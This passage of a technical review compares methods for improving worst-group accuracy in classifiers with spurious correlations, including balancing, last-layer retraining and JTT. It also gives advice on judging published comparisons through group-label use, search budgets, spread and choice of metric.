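| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 37 | 95% | 74% |

The blur flipped about 70% of the predictions for birds on the wrong background, compared with 7% or less for the others. The others are so numerous that they still made up 63% of the images whose predictions flipped. Kumar considers these false alarms fairly harmless, but they weaken the rebalancing. The background still matches the class in about 78% of the images used to train the second network, compared with 50% under true group balancing. That may explain much of the five-point gap in WGA between the inferred groups (80.8%) and the true ones.

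Some of the gain may come from balancing the classes rather than from finding the right examples. Drawing equally from the four inferred groups raises waterbirds from 23% of the training images to 50%. Kumar doesn't report a run with class balancing alone, which would separate the two effects.

The choice of disturbance also depends on a guess about the shortcut. A blur leaves colours and large shapes intact, so a network can still recognize a forest or a lake. If the shortcut were a small mark in the corner of an X-ray, the blur might erase it and flip the predictions for the images that follow the shortcut. Text would need a different disturbance. Kumar tested one dataset with one seed and did not vary the blur's kernel size, so it isn't clear how sensitive the method is to the choice of disturbance.

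### Balancing classes or groups

Balancing the training data is simpler still, because it needs no helper network. Idrissi and colleagues tested two ways to balance classes or groups. The first draws from each class or group equally often (sampling), and the second discards examples until each is as small as the smallest. The table shows test WGA with settings chosen by validation WGA.

| Method | Group labels in training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
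|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 85.5% | 79.7% | 67.6% | 61.3% |
| JTT | No | 85.6% | 75.6% | 67.5% | 67.8% |
| Class balancing by sampling | No | 86.1% | 82.9% | 68.0% | 67.5% |
| Class balancing by discarding | No | 82.4% | 79.9% | 64.9% | 51.2% |
| Group balancing by sampling | Yes | 87.6% | 84.3% | 69.6% | 72.0% |
| Group balancing by discarding | Yes | 89.1% | 85.6% | 68.9% | 71.8% |
| Group DRO | Yes | 87.1% | 86.9% | 78.0% | 69.9% |

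Class balancing by sampling did at least as well as JTT on three datasets and almost as well on CivilComments. With group labels, simple balancing did about as well as group DRO on every dataset except MultiNLI. Balancing MultiNLI by discarding examples leaves only about 9,100 of its 206,175 training pairs, and Idrissi and colleagues suspect that losing this much data does more harm than the fairly weak link between negation and contradiction.

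A method with few settings can still be sensitive to the ones it has. The balancing methods add no settings of their own, but they all still have four ordinary ones: learning rate, weight decay, batch size and stopping epoch. On CivilComments, the WGA of class balancing by sampling ranged from 52.6% to 68.3% even among the five best of its 50 combinations of settings. For the two group-balancing methods, the range among the five best was never wider than 2.7 points on any dataset.

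Sampling depends more on regularization than discarding does. For example, if a straight line can separate the classes, logistic regression trained without regularization converges to the line with the widest margin. Giving some examples more weight doesn't change that line, but discarding examples can. Large networks behave similarly in these experiments, although the proof covers only linear models.

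### When class balancing hurts

Idrissi and colleagues got good results from class balancing, but with the help of group labels. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* used fixed, standard settings without early stopping and found that balancing the classes by sampling or weighting made WGA collapse on CelebA and CivilComments, the two datasets with the largest class imbalance. The paper attributes the collapse to overfitting on the small group within the rare class, such as blond men in CelebA, whose few images the network sees repeatedly.

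The two studies are compatible. On CivilComments, the best sampling runs of Idrissi and colleagues stopped after about four epochs, while the later study trained for 20. Stopping early avoids the collapse but requires knowing when to stop.

Discarding has the opposite weakness, because it does harm when the common class contains a small group, which it shrinks too. On Waterbirds, cutting the landbirds down to the number of waterbirds leaves only about 56 of the 184 landbirds on water. On CelebA, discarding keeps all 1,387 blond men and triples their share of the data, while the men and women without blond hair remain about equally common. A user therefore needs to know the groups, at least roughly, to predict which kind of balancing is safe.

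As a compromise, *The Group Robustness is in the Details* proposes mixture balancing, which discards examples of the common class until a chosen ratio remains, such as 2:1, and then samples the classes equally. On Waterbirds and CivilComments, this beat balancing by discarding alone or sampling alone. But the ratio is a new setting, and the best value was different for each dataset. The table shows the balancing method selected under each criterion, with its test WGA.

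| Selection criterion | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation WGA | 2:1 mixture, 81.1% | Discarding, 74.1% | 3:1 mixture, 77.6% |
| Worst-class accuracy | 2:1 mixture, 81.1% | Discarding, 74.1% | 3:1 mixture, 77.6% |
| WGA over groups inferred as in uLA | Sampling, 79.9% | Discarding, 74.1% | 3:1 mixture, 77.6% |

Selecting by worst-class accuracy did no worse here than selecting with group labels. However, there were only a handful of options to choose from, and the Waterbirds validation set had balanced backgrounds, as usual, which helps selection.

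Balancing with true group labels doesn't always prevent worst-group accuracy (WGA) from collapsing. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) saw the same collapse on CelebA and CivilComments when they balanced groups by sampling or by weighting, but not when they discarded examples until the groups were equal in size.

### Retraining the last layer with balanced classes

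The simplest way to avoid this collapse may be to balance only when fitting the last layer. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* does this with its fixed-penalty version of DFR, drawing held-out examples equally from each class instead of each group. The table shows test WGA. Class-balanced ERM trains the whole network on the training and held-out data together.

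| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class-balanced ERM | 81.9% | 67.2% | 61.4% | 69.2% | 69.9% |
| Last layer, no balancing | 88.0% | 41.9% | 57.6% | 64.6% | 63.0% |
| Last layer, balanced classes | 92.6% | 73.7% | 80.4% | 64.7% | 77.9% |
| Last layer, balanced groups (DFR) | 92.4% | 87.0% | 81.8% | 70.8% | 83.0% |

On average, retraining with balanced classes reached 94% of DFR's WGA, compared with 76% without balancing. The ratio slightly overstates the result, since class-balanced ERM already reaches 84% of DFR's WGA. The average also hides a 13-point gap on CelebA. On MultiNLI, whose classes are already balanced, retraining was worse than ERM.

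The same paper found that no separate held-out set is necessary. Training on 95% of the data and retraining the last layer on the other 5%, with balanced classes in both steps, improved WGA by up to 17 points over class-balanced ERM on all the data. The experiments used no tuning and no group labels. The paper called this a "free lunch" and did not explain it. The gain is puzzling because both parts of the data have the same imbalance between groups.

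#### Where the gain comes from

Hill and colleagues, including that paper's first author, have since found a less surprising explanation. They varied the size of the small groups from 5% to 100% of the size of the large ones, separately for the training data and the held-out data. For a fair comparison, they gave ERM the held-out data as well. Retraining the last layer clearly improved on ERM only when the held-out data had better group balance than the training data. When the balance was worse, retraining lowered WGA.

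This explains the earlier results. On Waterbirds, the held-out images came from the standard validation set, which has balanced backgrounds. On CelebA and CivilComments, sampling had weakened the class-balanced ERM model used for comparison, which left more room for improvement.

The method still has a practical advantage, because a user who retrains the last layer doesn't have to find out beforehand which kind of balancing suits the whole network. Hill and colleagues combined four ways of training the network (no balancing, sampling, weighting and discarding) with the same four ways of retraining its last layer. Retraining with balanced classes generally brought WGA up to about the level of the best class-balanced ERM model, even when the network had been trained with a poor balancing method. On CelebA, for example, it restored WGA that had collapsed when the network was trained with weighting.

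With group labels, the choice of balancing method matters again. When Hill and colleagues balanced the held-out groups on CelebA, discarding examples did consistently better than sampling or weighting them.

### What the user still has to choose

Every method in this section involves some choices. The table lists the choices that the researchers made in advance and those that remain open on a new dataset.

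| Method | Fixed in advance | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| TAB | Two clusters per class, equal size after copying | Learning rate, weight decay, stopping rules for both networks |
| Blur test | Type and strength of the disturbance | Learning rate, weight decay, length of both training runs |
| Class balancing | Equal weight for every class | Sampling, discarding or a ratio between them, and all ordinary settings |
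| Class-balanced last-layer retraining | Penalty on the last layer | Size of the held-out part, settings of the ERM network, length of retraining |

Splitting each class into two clusters suits Waterbirds, where each class has two groups, but it can't separate all four groups in each UrbanCars class. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suggest using more clusters when the user knows the number of groups, which would make the number of clusters a setting.

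Making k-means faster adds another setting to tune. For very large datasets, a version that clusters small batches was also tested, but one of its default values had to be lowered before it could find small clusters. Results then varied much more and were sometimes clearly worse, probably because many batches contained no bias-conflicting example.

TAB stops training the helper when the helper's training accuracy no longer improves, but it stops training the final network according to average validation accuracy. The final network's training can therefore end during the temporary dip in average accuracy described earlier, while WGA is still rising. TAB's count of 1 doesn't reflect the WGA lost this way, because it includes only the settings listed for a search, not the choice of epoch.

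Fixed values can also reflect group information from earlier studies, as GEORGE's did. Most settings in *The Group Robustness is in the Details* are standard values from work on the same four benchmarks, including studies by Sagawa and colleagues and by Idrissi and colleagues, who used group labels to choose their values. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues avoided this problem by retuning every baseline without group labels, which is one reason their numbers look low.

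### Comparing them with tuned methods

The WGA figures from these papers can't be ranked against each other. The table shows why for Waterbirds, listing the ordinary model that each paper used for comparison.

| Method | Network | Comparison model | Method's WGA | Role of the validation set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAB | ResNet-18 | 44.9% | 55.9% | Average accuracy, weighted to the training mix |
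| Blur test | ResNet-50 | 57.3% | 80.8% | No group labels used |
| Class balancing by sampling | ResNet-50 | 85.5% | 86.1% | Selection by WGA |
| Class-balanced last-layer retraining | ResNet-50 | 81.9% | 92.6% | Half of it used for retraining |

The comparison models differ by 40 points, more than any of the methods gained. Model selection explains much of this difference. Idrissi and colleagues used group labels to pick their ERM model from 50 combinations, and it beat the blur method, which had no group labels. The network matters too. In *Group Robustness Under the Microscope*, Zhang (2025) reports that moving from the smallest to the largest version of one image network, with mixture balancing, raised WGA on Waterbirds from 69.2% to 81.1%, about as much as TAB gained over ERM.

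A fair test would give every method the same network, data and labels. The TAB study comes closest, but it put the competing methods at a disadvantage by using average accuracy to choose their settings. Selecting by worst-class accuracy doesn't need group labels either, and it usually gives better models. With a better criterion, JTT might have beaten TAB on Waterbirds. The study also didn't test class-balanced last-layer retraining, which appeared at about the same time and is the most obvious alternative for a user with only class labels.

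Such a user could easily run both, since retraining a last layer takes little time once an ERM network exists. But choosing the better of the two still requires a selection criterion.

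## How to judge a published comparison

The same method can produce very different results on the same dataset, depending on who ran it. The table shows test worst-group accuracy (WGA) on Waterbirds in four studies.

| Study | Selection criterion | ERM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Validation WGA | 72.6% | 91.4% |
| Idrissi and colleagues | Validation WGA | 85.5% | 87.1% |
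| Yang and colleagues | Validation WGA | 69.1% | 78.6% |
| Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues | Average accuracy, training mix | 44.9% | 68.5% |

A new method with a WGA of 88% would beat group DRO by almost 20 points in the last study and lose to it by more than three points in the first. Many papers copy their baselines from earlier work, so the source of each number is worth checking.

*Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* introduces SCER, which adds a penalty to group DRO that discourages the classifier from using features that differ between groups of the same class. SCER reached 91.2% on Waterbirds, 12.6 points above a group DRO result taken from Yang and colleagues. However, Liu and colleagues list 91.4% for group DRO, slightly above SCER's result. The paper also separately compares SCER with an early-stopped version of group DRO, which it describes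 as the strongest.

### Find every use of group labels

Group labels can influence the choice of checkpoint, the value of a fixed constant or the data split, and these details are often in an appendix.

An appendix table in the SCER paper sorts the competing methods by the group labels they need. It lists ERM and seven others as needing none in training or validation. But the paper selects models for all of them by worst-group accuracy (WGA), which requires group labels, so a user without those labels can't expect the same results from ERM.

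The results can also show that a method used group labels. When classes are equal in size, a large gain from class weighting is a reason to check for this. ReWeight, one of the seven, is supposed to weight examples by how common their class is. On a set of coloured digits with two classes of almost equal size, such weights would barely change training, yet ReWeight reached a WGA of 73.4%, compared with 30.9% for ERM. Its weights almost certainly came from the groups, which fits the paper's statement that all baselines had group labels for training and validation.

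The same paper combines SCER with groups inferred by EIIL, as evidence that SCER can work without group labels. This combination had an average accuracy of 72.6% ± 5.5, compared with 68.2% ± 7.0 for DRO on EIIL's groups, so the 4.4-point lead is smaller than either spread. The experiment used 50,000 training images, 10,000 test images and no validation images, so it is unclear how the hyperparameters and the checkpoint were chosen.

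A title can mislead too. Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation-Free Group Robustness via Loss-Based Resampling*, describe a forerunner of EVaLS. They train an ERM network on 80% of the data and divide each class in the other 20% into examples the network gets right and examples it gets wrong. They then refit the last layer on an equal number of examples from each of these sets, chosen by their loss. None of these steps uses a group label, but the experiments depend on group labels in three ways:

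- Ghaznavi and colleagues chose the number of examples per set by validation WGA.
- They aimed for a number that roughly balanced the true groups, which was about 30 on Waterbirds and nearly 700 on CelebA.
- For their most extreme version of Waterbirds, they removed every bird on the wrong background from the network's training set but kept 44 of them in the part used for refitting.

The third point affects the paper's main claim, that its method beats deep feature reweighting (DFR) when the spurious correlation is strong, even though DFR uses true group labels. On Waterbirds, the method beat DFR only in the two versions where the refitting data had a weaker correlation than the training data. In the version with a 95% correlation in both, DFR scored higher, 88.8% to 86.9%. A user whose data contain no bias-conflicting examples would have none for refitting either.

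### Check the mix of groups in the validation set

Even average accuracy benefits from group labels if someone used them to build the validation set, as in Waterbirds, where the validation backgrounds are balanced. To show how much this can matter, the table compares the ERM model of Liu and colleagues with a hypothetical model that is 90% accurate in every group.

| Model | Average accuracy, standard validation mix | Average accuracy, training mix |
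|---|---|---|
| ERM | 85.9% | 97.3% |
| 90% in every group | 90.0% | 90.0% |

The standard Waterbirds validation set favours the robust model by four points, while a random part of the training data would favour ERM by seven. A paper can therefore report good label-free selection on Waterbirds that wouldn't work on a user's own data. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues remove the robust model's advantage by weighting each group by its share of the training data. This weighting also requires group labels, but only for that correction.

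ERM's average test accuracy usually shows which mix of groups a paper uses to report its results. It is 97.7% in the study by Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues and 84.1% in the SCER paper. The validation data may be weighted differently, so its weighting still needs checking.

Waterbirds isn't the only benchmark whose validation set is more balanced than its training set. In the SCER paper's main experiments on coloured digits, colour matches the class for 80% to 99% of the training images but only half of the validation images. CelebA is a harder test of label-free selection because blond men are about as rare in its validation set as in its training set. If a criterion works on Waterbirds but fails on CelebA, the balanced validation set in Waterbirds may be the reason.

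### Compare the search budgets

A comparison can be unfair even if every method has the same hyperparameters. *Different Horses for Different Courses* (Ganesh, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) re-examined a fairness benchmark that had trained each method with a single set of ordinary hyperparameters. The benchmark had ranked HSIC first for its balance of accuracy and fairness. HSIC penalizes a model for statistical dependence on a sensitive attribute such as race.

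Ganesh and colleagues took seven methods and seven tabular datasets from the benchmark. For each dataset, they tried seven combinations of batch size, learning rate and network size. They also tested each method at three strengths of its fairness setting and repeated the runs with different seeds. Their main fairness measure was demographic parity, which compares how often the model makes a positive prediction for each group.

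On Adult, a dataset of census records, the methods PRemover and DiffDP matched or beat HSIC under some of the new settings. With a large batch and a high learning rate, most of the methods that had done well failed to converge, while two adversarial methods that had looked weak gave good fairness scores. HSIC also lost its lead on two small datasets. It estimates dependence by comparing examples within a batch, and small datasets call for small batches.

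Ganesh and colleagues then kept only each method's best trade-offs between accuracy and fairness across all settings. HSIC, PRemover and DiffDP were strong on Adult, and all seven methods were competitive on a dataset of German credit records. When methods perform this similarly, running time can decide between them. On KDD Census, another set of census records, one run took 6 minutes 50 seconds with DiffDP and about 10 minutes with HSIC.

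These results don't include WGA, and the study describes no separate validation step for picking the best runs. Picking runs by their final scores overstates the performance a user would get, especially for methods whose results vary a lot. Still, Joshi and colleagues' retuning on UrbanCars suggests the same conclusion for group robustness.

A paper should therefore report the ranges searched, the number of trials and the number of seeds for every method. The SCER paper's description of its search gives the ranges and the number of seeds (three), but not the number of trials. SCER is the same as group DRO when both of its penalties are set to zero, so its search has two extra settings with which to find a better validation score. The paper does report results for different penalty values, which is a useful check on tuning. On coloured digits with a 95% correlation, WGA was 70.7% without the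 penalties and between 71.6% and 72.8% at every other combination tested, so the gain is small but doesn't depend on one particular combination.

#### A comparison with unequal budgets

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested five ways to correct an image classifier that already relies on a shortcut. Besides DFR and group DRO, they included three methods based on explaining a network's decisions:

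- P-ClArC finds the direction in the network's features that encodes the shortcut and removes it.
- RR-ClArC trains the network further with a penalty for being sensitive to that direction.
- CFKD alters images until the network changes its prediction. A teacher judges whether the true class has changed, and the network trains further on the images where it hasn't.

The comparison covers nine versions of five datasets. Eight had 800 training and 200 validation images, with eight training and two validation images in each small group. The validation data had the same spurious correlation as the training data, as it would for most users. The table gives means over the nine versions, calculated from the published results with true group labels. Average group accuracy weights the four groups equally.

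| Method | Settings tried | Average group accuracy | WGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | None | 64.7% | 22.3% |
| DFR | Fixed defaults | 68.8% | 35.8% |
| Group DRO | Five weight decays | 71.3% | 48.4% |
| P-ClArC | Extensive grid search | 75.2% | 47.9% |
| RR-ClArC | Extensive grid search | 78.9% | 60.5% |
| CFKD | Values close to its published code | 84.1% | 63.4% |

The two ClArC methods had much larger searches than DFR and group DRO, which may explain part of their lead. DFR was also at a disadvantage because it refitted the last layer on images the classifier had trained on. In most cases the classifier already got all of these right, so there was little left to correct. Delzer and Bender point this out and explain that holding back images would have left every method with less training data.

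CFKD used no large search and no group labels, but it relied on a teacher in place of a human expert. The teacher was a second network that Delzer and Bender had trained on a version of the data with equal groups. It made about 4,000 judgements per dataset, one for each of four altered versions of 1,000 original images. An expert could label the group of every original with only 1,000 decisions, but only if they already knew what the shortcut was.

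### Compare the lead with the spread

When a small group has only two validation images, one image changes average group accuracy by 12.5 points. Delzer and Bender used average group accuracy to select models for every method except CFKD, so chance strongly influenced which models they kept.

In their second set of experiments, Delzer and Bender repeated the tests with groups inferred by SpRAy, which clusters images by the features the network relied on, and some scores changed by more than 20 points. On one version of a synthetic dataset of squares, SpRAy mislabelled only about three of 1,000 images, yet RR-ClArC's WGA rose from 53.6% to 75.2%. On a dataset of smiling faces, group DRO did far better with inferred labels (40.8%) than with true ones (4.8%), even though SpRAy mislabelled many images in the small groups. Delzer and Bender attribute such swings to the tiny validation groups.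 Their results tables give no spread over seeds, so a 20-point lead on a single dataset may be chance, and the means over nine cases are more reliable.

A small reported spread can also understate how much results vary. The SCER paper reruns only the selected hyperparameters with three seeds, so its spread leaves out variation from the hyperparameter search. On Waterbirds, SCER reached a worst-group accuracy of 91.2% ± 0.2 and DFR reached 91.0% ± 0.3. If waterbirds on land are the worst group for both, the difference is about one of 642 test images. DFR appears only in the appendix because the main table includes only methods that use group labels throughout training and validation.

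### Match the measure to the use

Which method ranks first can depend on the measure used. Delzer and Bender compared methods on one version of Camelyon17, a dataset of tissue images from different hospitals. DFR had the highest average group accuracy, at 81.8% compared with 81.0% for group DRO, but its worst-group accuracy was only 60.5%, compared with 75.6% for group DRO.

WGA has a blind spot of its own, because it doesn't count how many predictions of a class are wrong. Let $\pi$ be the share of patients with a disease, $r$ the share of ill patients whom a model recognizes, and $s$ the share of healthy patients it classifies correctly. The precision of its positive predictions is

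$$\frac{\pi r}{\pi r+(1-\pi)(1-s)} .$$

In this invented example, 100 of 1,000 patients are ill, and each model is equally accurate on all groups within a class.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients recognized | 60 of 100 | 88 of 100 |
| Healthy patients classified correctly | 882 of 900 | 792 of 900 |
| WGA | 60% | 88% |
| False alarms | 18 | 108 |
| Precision | 77% | 45% |

Model B is probably the better choice if a doctor reviews every alarm, but if an alarm leads straight to a risky treatment, the harm from its 108 false alarms may outweigh the benefit of finding 28 additional cases. Yang and colleagues, whose benchmark showed the same conflict, also report calibration error, which measures how far a model's confidence is from its accuracy.

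A method can raise WGA just by predicting the rare class more often, as Seo and Han's rescaling did on CelebA. ERM with an adjusted threshold is therefore a useful baseline when classes are imbalanced, provided it uses the same validation labels as the new method.

### What to report

Researchers could answer most of these questions with a short table for each method and dataset. The table below shows how Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues ran JTT on coloured digits. The task is to recognize the digit, and in the training data each digit has its own colour in about 98% of its images.

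| Item | JTT on coloured digits |
|---|---|
| Group labels in training | None |
| Group labels in validation | None |
| Group labels in testing | Used to compute WGA |
| Candidates | 25 combinations of first-stage length and upsampling factor, with learning rate and weight decay taken from ERM |
| Selection criterion | Average validation accuracy, also used for early stopping |
| Test WGA | 57.2% ± 3.6 over three seeds |
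| Selection loss | About 4.6 points |
| Average test accuracy | 92.1% |
| Total computing | 14.8 times as long as one run of TAB, plus the search for ERM's settings |

For Waterbirds, the table should also show how the validation average weights the groups. For a method like CFKD, it should include a count of the teacher's judgements. If precision matters for the intended use, the table should have a row for it.

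Selection loss is the item papers most often omit, although anyone who has computed test WGA for every candidate can report it. Because it depends on test results, it must not inform the selection. Reporting it lets readers distinguish a weak method from a poor choice of settings. On the coloured digits, TAB reached 63.3% and JTT's best setting about 61.8%, so even perfect selection would not have put JTT ahead. On Waterbirds, a better selection criterion could have reversed the ranking.
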